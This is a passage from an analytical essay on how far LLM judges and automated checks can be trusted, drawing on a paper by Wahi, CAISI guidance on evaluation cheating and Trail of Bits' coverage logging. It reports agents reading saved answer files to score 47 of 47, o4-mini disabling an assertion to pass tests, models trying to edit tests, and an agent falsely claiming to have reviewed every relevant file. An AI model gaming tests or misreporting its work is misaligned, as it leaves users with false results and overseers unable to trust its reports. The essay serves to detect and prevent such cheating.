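The fourth question matters even when nobody retrains a model. For several months, Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran systems that rewrite an agent's written instructions, test the agent and keep the changes that raise its score. The model's settings stay fixed, but the judge's verdicts still determine which instructions survive. The work covered contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. The paper, published in September 2026, sorts eleven failures into four classes, with examples such as these:

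| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | A judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded its errors, and praised this as defensive. |
| Faults in the scoring program | A change replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The program counted each unreadable answer as a 3, which improved the measured error from 0.96 to 0.92. |
| Wrong reference answers | A data error marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. |
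| Reward hacking | Agents found saved answer files and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to files, they scored 68.1%. |

A more impartial judge would help mainly with the first class. In the second, the error came from a few lines of code that nobody had thought of as part of the judge. OpenHands avoids that mistake by treating an unreadable verdict as "not done".

#### A judge that did well on its practice cases

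Wahi also tuned a judge of code quality to match reference scores from 1 to 5. It gave the exact reference score 80% of the time on a tuning set of 15 code directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

This looks like overfitting, and Wahi treats it that way, but the source of the reference scores also changed. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. If the engineers' 15 were also the tuning set, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of those (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Part of the drop may therefore come from the judge disagreeing with another model rather than with people. Either way, the 80% agreement rate was a poor predictor of agreement on the other directories.

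Four rewrites of the judge's rubric failed to raise agreement above the original 46.3%. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is five more directories out of 54, but only three more than the original judge matched. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain may not be reliable.

#### Rules that no model can overrule

Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge as an adviser and let fixed rules overrule it. A program rejects any proposed change to the agent's instructions that

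- adds more than one worked example,
- makes more than two edits (or five, if a model has diagnosed a need for restructuring),
- tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands, or
- breaks the format that the rest of the system relies on.

If a change passes, a model reviews it. The system then reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate on the practice cases has fallen. Separate models diagnose problems, write changes and review them, and none can apply a change. If there are enough cases, the system also hides some from all three models.

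Wahi also adds a *canary*, a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came by accident from a contract case whose faulty reference answer called a single period a fatal violation. The agents that had read the answer files passed that case.

Wahi counts 13 changes that the checks rejected or reversed over about 50 rounds. The reviewing model had approved six of them, but those six lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases are good evidence for measuring results instead of trusting a model's review of the proposal.

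The other seven are less convincing. Two were rejections for adding too many examples, and Wahi explains that the optimizer's instructions had allowed three while the program allowed one. The count also includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi elsewhere credits a human audit with catching it. Wahi calls the work a field report, and it has no controlled comparison to show how much each rule contributed.

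Fixed rules also catch only what somebody anticipated. The program looks for known phrases to find instructions to read files, so it misses instructions worded differently. When the reviewing model rejects a change, the optimizer can see the objections and revise the change up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may just be better tailored to the reviewer.

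### NIST's advice on cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched for cheating in the records of its own agent tests. CAISI's *Background* counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model understood that.

In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an *assertion* fail. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program when something is wrong. The model disabled the assertion instead of fixing the bug, and it passed the tests. CAISI found five such successes by o4-mini across 498 tasks. Several models also tried editing the tests, but this never worked because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

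CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. With five cases among 498 runs, a random sample of 20 runs has about an 81% chance of missing all five. CAISI therefore recommends having AI models read every transcript and people confirm what the models flag. It found it useful to start with rules that flagged too much and then narrow them, because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases the models miss.

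CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each transcript, including the agent's commands and their results. Each model flags possible cheating with a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct errors that all three share.

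CAISI advises developers to keep agents from editing anything used in scoring, add tests the agents can't see, remove leftover answers, and state exactly the rules the evaluator will enforce. CAISI had once told agents not to look up additional details about a software flaw, even though it considered downloading the software's source code legitimate. When it clarified rules like this one, its reviewers also raised fewer false alarms. Wahi's optimizer and checking program had a similar problem because they worked from different limits.

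### Four checks on the 100-file review

The agent has read 40 of the 100 files in the folder, all of them relevant. Of the 60 files it left unopened, 40 are relevant and 20 are not. It reports that it has reviewed every relevant file, but it has read only 40 of 80, so its correct score is 50%.

**A self-report** gives 100% and costs nothing extra. The user learns of the problem only if something later goes wrong.

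**A second model** that reads the conversation may do better, depending on how the agent misreports. If the agent opens 40 of 100 files but claims to have read 80, a careful judge can notice this from the conversation, even without the measured list that OverclaimBench gave its judge. If the agent instead says that the 60 unopened files were irrelevant, a judge that can't open them has little besides their names to go on. It may well accept the narrower scope and confirm that the agent read 100% of the relevant files.

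**A tool-log check** compares the files the agent opened with the contents of the folder. It finds 40 opened and 60 unopened, and it doesn't count a file as opened if the agent only listed its name. The security company Trail of Bits built a similar tool, aicov, for its searches for bugs in open-source software. According to *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), Codex tended to skip code even when told to read all of it, so the company's engineers wrote aicov to record which lines Codex had read.

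But the log can't show which of the 60 unopened files are relevant, so the agent's score could be anywhere from 40% (if all of them are) to 100% (if none are). It also can't show whether the agent understood the files it opened.

Adding the logged measure to the agent's goal can backfire. When Trail of Bits asked Codex both to find bugs in a program called zlib and to cover more of its code, Codex pursued coverage and found bugs poorly. The engineers then removed coverage from the prompt. They had Codex pick the five most promising areas, gave each area its own session, and used another session to explore the rest freely.

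A person can check whether the unopened files are relevant by reading a random sample of them. If they open ten of the 60, between four and nine will be relevant about 98% of the time, which puts the estimated score between 43% and 63%. Finding even one relevant file disproves the report, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 400,000. The person needs the log to know which files the agent skipped.

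Sampling is much less likely to catch a small omission. If the agent had read 79 of the 80 relevant files, it would have left 21 files unopened. A sample of ten of those would include the relevant one only 48% of the time, even if it held the only serious defect.

| Check | Score it gives | What it covers | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | Only the agent's claim | None | False claims |
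| Second model | 100% if it accepts the agent's scope | What appears in the conversation | One call to a small model per turn | Relevant files that the agent dismissed |
| Tool log | Between 40% and 100% | Every file | Building the logger, then almost nothing | Relevance and careless reading |
| Log and human sample | Usually 43% to 63% | Ten of the 60 unopened files | A person's time to read ten files | Small omissions and careless reading |

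Anthropic says the second model typically adds negligible overhead compared with the main work. In the one run for which Wahi kept full accounts, the fixed checks used almost no resources. Diagnosing problems, writing changes and reviewing them took about 15,000 tokens, and rerunning the tests took about 45 million. So it makes sense to run the log check on every job and use its list of unopened files to direct the checks that take more compute or human time. For instance, a second model that can open files could sort all 60 by relevance, and a person could check a sample of those it marked irrelevant.

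The user could also add a simple test of honesty by including a canary, a relevant file that nobody can open, such as one encrypted with a discarded key. Any report that the agent reviewed every relevant file would then be false. This catches only the least careful overclaims, because an agent could admit that it couldn't open the canary and still hide the 40 files it had skipped.

### When the judge knows less than the agent

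One objection to all these checks is that the judge may reject good work because it lacks information the agent had, such as a good reason to skip a file. One of Wahi's agents correctly identified an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal as a contract's main violation, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. CAISI's reviewing models at first struggled to tell whether an agent had completed its task, and they flagged some legitimate solutions as cheating.

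CAISI fixed much of this by giving the reviewers the original score and the intended solution. The agent isn't supposed to see the intended solution, so a judge who has it can know more than the agent about what counts as success, even if the judge knows less about how the work went. Hidden tests give a judge the same advantage.

Checking a claim also takes less knowledge than doing the work. A log can refute an agent's claim to have opened all 100 files even if it doesn't record what the files say.

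In the tests by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 could still usually tell its own working fixes from its failed ones, so Brownell's claim to VentureBeat that the model doing the work "is the worst judge of whether it's done" goes too far. An agent's knowledge is useful evidence, but a separate judge should decide whether the work is done. The file-reviewing agent could list each file it skipped with a reason, and the judge could open a few to check the reasons.

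Trail of Bits also uses the agent's knowledge before the work starts by having Codex draft the goal, look for ways a lazy model could satisfy it, and close those loopholes. Because the agent is helping to write the standard for its own work, somebody else should read the draft. When the company searched for bugs in the programming language Rust, two different models had to accept each finding, and a person checked it before submission.

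The objection is stronger when the verdict depends on judging the whole job, such as whether a design is good or whether an odd file matters in light of the other 99. Brownell recommends loops like /goal for work with a verifiable end, and a human decision for work that needs design judgment. The human will often have read less than the agent, but a user who asked for a review of "every relevant file" is the best authority on what they meant by "relevant".
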